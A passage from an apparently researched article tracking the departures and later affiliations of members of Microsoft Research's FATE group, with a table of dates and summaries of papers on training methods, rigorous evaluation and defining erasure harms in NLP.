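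Some of Diaz's work at Google was closer to FATE's broader concerns. He helped adapt "Datasheets for Datasets" to collections of art, and he and two colleagues interviewed doctors about a fictional AI assistant that would record their consultations. The doctors worried, among other things, that people would censor themselves and that errors in the records could affect which patients qualified for services. Diaz still writes papers with people he worked with at FATE.

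### Wallach moves up

Hanna Wallach has stayed at Microsoft. In early 2026, Microsoft Research listed her in FATE as a vice president and distinguished scientist, up from partner research manager.

Much of her work is now about measurement, the task of her Sociotechnical Alignment Center. For example, a team has to decide what counts as demeaning before it can measure how often a chatbot demeans people. This is partly a question about language and society, which helps explain why the center employs linguists as well as researchers and applied scientists. One of the applied scientists, Jean Garcia-Gathright, wrote a paper with Diaz in 2018 on how to tell whether listeners are satisfied with the music they discover.

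Microsoft Research describes the center as part of the company's investment in responsible AI and says on Wallach's staff page that it "bridges research and practice". Wallach was already doing some of this in 2018, when she and her colleagues advised the product team correcting the facial analysis software. She now leads a permanent team for such work and has remained a member of FATE.

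## Where did the other researchers and postdocs go?

When Microsoft Research advertised a postdoc to start in July 2022, it named eleven FATE researchers, seven in New York and four in Montréal. By May 2026, the group's published list still included five of them, all from New York: Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Miro Dudík, Hanna Wallach and Jenn Wortman Vaughan. It no longer included Alex Chouldechova and Hal Daumé, also of New York, or anyone from the Montréal team of Nicolas Le Roux, Q. Vera Liao, Alexandra Olteanu and Koustuv Saha. Daumé, Liao and Saha are now professors in the United States. Le Roux and Olteanu have published with Mila as their affiliation, and Chouldechova's next job is unclear.

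Applications for the postdoc were due in December 2021, so the two lists are nearly four and a half years apart. Comparing them misses Su Lin Blodgett, who was a postdoc in Montréal until 2022, became a principal researcher and had left by the second list. It also shows little about the newcomers. The May 2026 list adds Agathe Balayn, a postdoc; Darya Moldavskaya, a technical program manager; and Wesley Deng, who was not yet listed on 22 February.

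The table covers the six missing researchers and Blodgett. Some of the dates are those on which someone saved a copy of a page.

| Researcher | Last good evidence at Microsoft | First sign of leaving | Later post or affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koustuv Saha | Late 2021 | Fall 2023 | Assistant professor, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| Nicolas Le Roux | Late 2021 | March 2025 | Mila |
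| Hal Daumé | December 2023 | November 2025 | Professor, University of Maryland (a post he already held) |
| Q. Vera Liao | 2025 | December 2025 | Associate professor, University of Michigan |
| Alex Chouldechova | 18 December 2025 | 2 February 2026 | Unclear |
| Su Lin Blodgett | 22 February 2026 | 2 April 2026 | Mila |
| Alexandra Olteanu | 22 February 2026 | 4 April 2026 | Mila |

Most of the researchers who remained in May seem to have stayed through the summer. In September 2026, the Bluesky profiles of Barocas, Dudík, Wallach and Wortman Vaughan still mentioned Microsoft Research, according to copies on Flashes, a site that displays Bluesky profiles.

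### Three professors

Saha finished his doctorate at Georgia Tech in 2021, worked at FATE Montréal as a senior researcher and became an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in fall 2023, according to the university's page *Koustuv Saha*. He can't have spent much more than two years in the group, about as long as a postdoc. He uses social media posts and sensor data to study people's behavior and wellbeing, and examines the harm that inferences from such data might do. He evidently still works on the group's subject, since the university lists fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI among his research interests.

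When Daumé left Microsoft, he already had a job at the University of Maryland. He was an associate professor there when he joined Microsoft's New York lab in June 2017, and he became a full professor a year later. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Daumé, 2023) listed both jobs as current on 17 December 2023, so he held them together for at least six and a half years. By November 2025, a profile he wrote described him as "formerly" at Microsoft Research, so he left sometime between those two dates.

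At Maryland, Hal Daumé III works on language technology and leads TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI funded by the US National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He also directs the university's broader AI institute, AIM, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Hal Daumé III*. In late 2025, AIM was adding up to 30 faculty posts, with openings in subjects such as accessibility and social justice.

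Liao came to Microsoft from IBM Research. In January 2024 she was a principal researcher at FATE Montréal, according to a talk announcement in Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2024). In a November 2025 copy of her own profile, she described herself as a researcher at Microsoft and an "incoming" associate professor at the University of Michigan. Neither the New York list nor the Montréal list included her in December 2025, which suggests that she moved around the second half of that year, although the profile may already have been out of date in November.

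The University of Michigan now lists Q. Vera Liao as an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science. Her research there is close to her work at Microsoft. She studies how to explain AI systems and communicate their uncertainty, so that people know how far to trust them.

### Two incomplete trails

Le Roux's current employer is less clear. In November 2026, Mila's page *Nicolas Le Roux* still listed him as a research scientist at Microsoft, with adjunct posts at McGill University and the Université de Montréal. But *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, March 2025) gave Mila as his only affiliation and a personal email address for correspondence. He was also not on the staff list of Microsoft's Montréal lab in April 2026.

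The paper and the staff list are better evidence than the Mila page. That page includes the 2025 paper among Le Roux's publications, but his job title may not have been updated too. He had probably left Microsoft by March 2025. Mila is the last place we can trace him to, and we can't tell from that affiliation who pays his salary.

The paper is about training language models and has little to do with fairness. During training on math problems, a model produces both right and wrong answers, and learning only from the right ones would waste effort. But a simple training method keeps pushing down the probability of old wrong answers even after the model has stopped giving them, and eventually the model breaks down. Le Roux and colleagues reduce the weight of a wrong answer as the model becomes less likely to produce it, while continuing to train fully on the right ones. With this method and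 careful selection of training data, they got models with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to match the performance of one with 70 billion.

Most of Le Roux's other papers on the Mila page also deal with training methods, but one examines how regulation and culture, the makeup of the data, and access to computing resources together influence who benefits from machine learning. It argues that researchers who study these factors separately miss how they affect one another.

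Alex Chouldechova, who studies fairness in data-driven decisions, especially in criminal justice and human services, left more recently. Her Microsoft Research staff profile placed her in FATE in early December 2025, and she was still on the Microsoft Research list on 18 December. By 2 February 2026, Microsoft Research had removed her name from it.

She was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University from 2014 to 2024, which overlapped with some of her time in FATE. Unlike Daumé, she had left her university post before her name disappeared, so it is hard to guess where she went. She may even have moved to another part of Microsoft.

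### How FATE Montréal emptied

Fernando Diaz led the Montréal team until he left for Google in 2020. Microsoft hired Luke Stark as a postdoc for the summer of 2018. In 2021 he reportedly turned down a Google grant because of how the company had treated Timnit Gebru.

The team shrank as Saha, Le Roux and Liao left. On 28 December 2025, Microsoft Research listed only two people on the Montréal page, Blodgett and Olteanu, both principal researchers.

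As a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Blodgett interned at Microsoft in New York in summer 2019, working with Barocas, Daumé and Wallach. After her doctorate she joined the Montréal lab as a postdoc. She wrote on her website in May 2022 that she was continuing as a senior researcher, and in September 2025 that she was now a principal researcher. By 2 April 2026, she described herself there as "previously" in FATE.

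She therefore left within about seven months of her promotion. FATE's main list still included her and Olteanu on 22 February 2026, so she probably left between then and the start of April, though she may have left slightly earlier if Microsoft was slow to update the page.

Alexandra Olteanu, one of the team's founding members, had come from a fellowship at IBM. Her Microsoft Research staff profile was still online in January 2026, but she was missing from the lab's staff list by 4 April and from FATE's by 6 May. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, June 2026) lists Mila as the only affiliation for both her and Blodgett.

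Olteanu has very likely left Microsoft, although Mila's page *Alexandra Olteanu* still described her as a principal researcher there in late November 2026. That page has the same weakness as Le Roux's, because it includes the June paper, in which she didn't mention Microsoft. Her Bluesky profile didn't mention the company in September either, but it may never have done so.

It is less clear that she moved to Mila, because she was already an "associate industry member" there while she worked for Microsoft. She may have kept that affiliation after dropping her Microsoft one. Blodgett's new employer is also uncertain, because the June paper is the only evidence that connects her with Mila after Microsoft.

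By 19 May 2026, Microsoft Research listed nobody on the Montréal team's page. It last edited the page on 9 December 2025, but the copy from 28 December still listed both names. The list must therefore have changed without an edit to the page, perhaps because the website automatically removes people when the company closes their staff profiles. We can't tell from the December edit when either of them left.

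No announcement of Blodgett's and Olteanu's exits or published reason for them was found, though one may exist. The team was still seeking interns in December 2025, but that doesn't show whether the two later decided to leave or Microsoft decided to end the team.

The wider lab in Montréal continued. In April 2026, its page (Microsoft Research, 2017) listed ten full-time members and still included FATE among the lab's research areas. One of the ten, Moldavskaya, who managed programs, was also on FATE's list in May. So the group still had one listed member at the Montréal lab, but all the researchers on the old team had gone.

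In 2025, Blodgett was a general chair of FAccT 2026, the main conference on fairness in computing, planned for Montréal.

### Working together after leaving

Former members can keep writing papers with people still in the group. The clearest example is *Rigor in AI*, which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in September 2025. ML Anthology's index of Alexandra Olteanu's papers lists ten authors for it. Olteanu, Blodgett, Balayn and Barocas were in FATE at the time, while Diaz had left Microsoft five years earlier. Another co-author was Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former colleague at Google.

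They argue that AI research and practice need a broader idea of rigor, informed by work on responsible AI. Suppose a company tests whether its chatbot is "safe" by counting how often it uses words from a list of insults. Even if the company counted perfectly and reported the result honestly, it would learn little about safety, because a chatbot can give dangerous advice politely. A careful researcher would also have to explain what "safe" means and why the test is a good way to measure it. Olteanu's staff profile lists much the same priorities for her work on rigor: clear concepts, measurement and evaluation.

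The other 2025 paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, has 20 authors. Wallach is the first and Abigail Jacobs the last, and the two had already written about measurement together in 2021. Chouldechova, Blodgett and Olteanu, who are also authors, were all still at Microsoft when another major conference, ICML, accepted the paper in May 2025, so it is weaker evidence than "Rigor in AI" that collaborations continue after someone leaves.

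Its argument starts from the fact that evaluators often want to measure things they can't observe directly, such as how much a system stereotypes people. Social scientists have long had this problem with ideas like democracy, which people define in many ways. As Liu and colleagues explain, Wallach and her co-authors recommend that evaluators define the broad idea precisely for their own setting before designing a test, and afterward check whether the test measures what they intended. An evaluator who skips the definition and borrows an existing test may get a score without knowing what it means.

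In June 2026, when Blodgett and Olteanu were no longer listed at Microsoft, they and their co-authors applied this approach to "erasure", as when a system leaves a group of people or their history out of a text. Erasure is a representational harm, a type of harm that Crawford, Wallach and Barocas had drawn attention to in FATE's early years. Some existing definitions were so broad that evaluators couldn't tell what to look for, and others were too specific to one task, such as labeling images, to use easily elsewhere.

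Liu and colleagues reviewed research from fields including linguistics, sociology and law, and discussed examples of text from AI systems. They concluded that an evaluator has to specify six things. Suppose an AI system summarizes a news article about a police shooting and writes that "a man died" without mentioning that an officer shot him:

- The target is what the system may have erased, here the officer's responsibility.
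- The object of analysis is the text under examination, the summary.
- The base knowledge is the information that the text should reflect, in this case the original article.
- The background conditions are the unjust patterns that the system should not repeat, such as a history of reporting that obscures police violence.
- The alternative is a text that repeats those patterns less, for example a summary saying that an officer shot the man.
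- The de-emphasis is the way in which the target receives less attention than it does in the alternative, which here is a complete omission.

The base knowledge keeps evaluators from unfairly blaming the system, for example for not saying who fired when the article didn't say either. The background conditions matter because every summary omits something, and most omissions harm nobody. Choosing these conditions requires a moral judgment, and two evaluators could reasonably disagree about the same summary. The definition doesn't settle such disagreements, but it requires evaluators to state their judgments openly so that others can see where they differ.

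The project had begun while Blodgett and Olteanu were still at Microsoft. According to a footnote, it started as part of a collaboration between Microsoft Research and Mila, and a grant from that collaboration paid for some of it.
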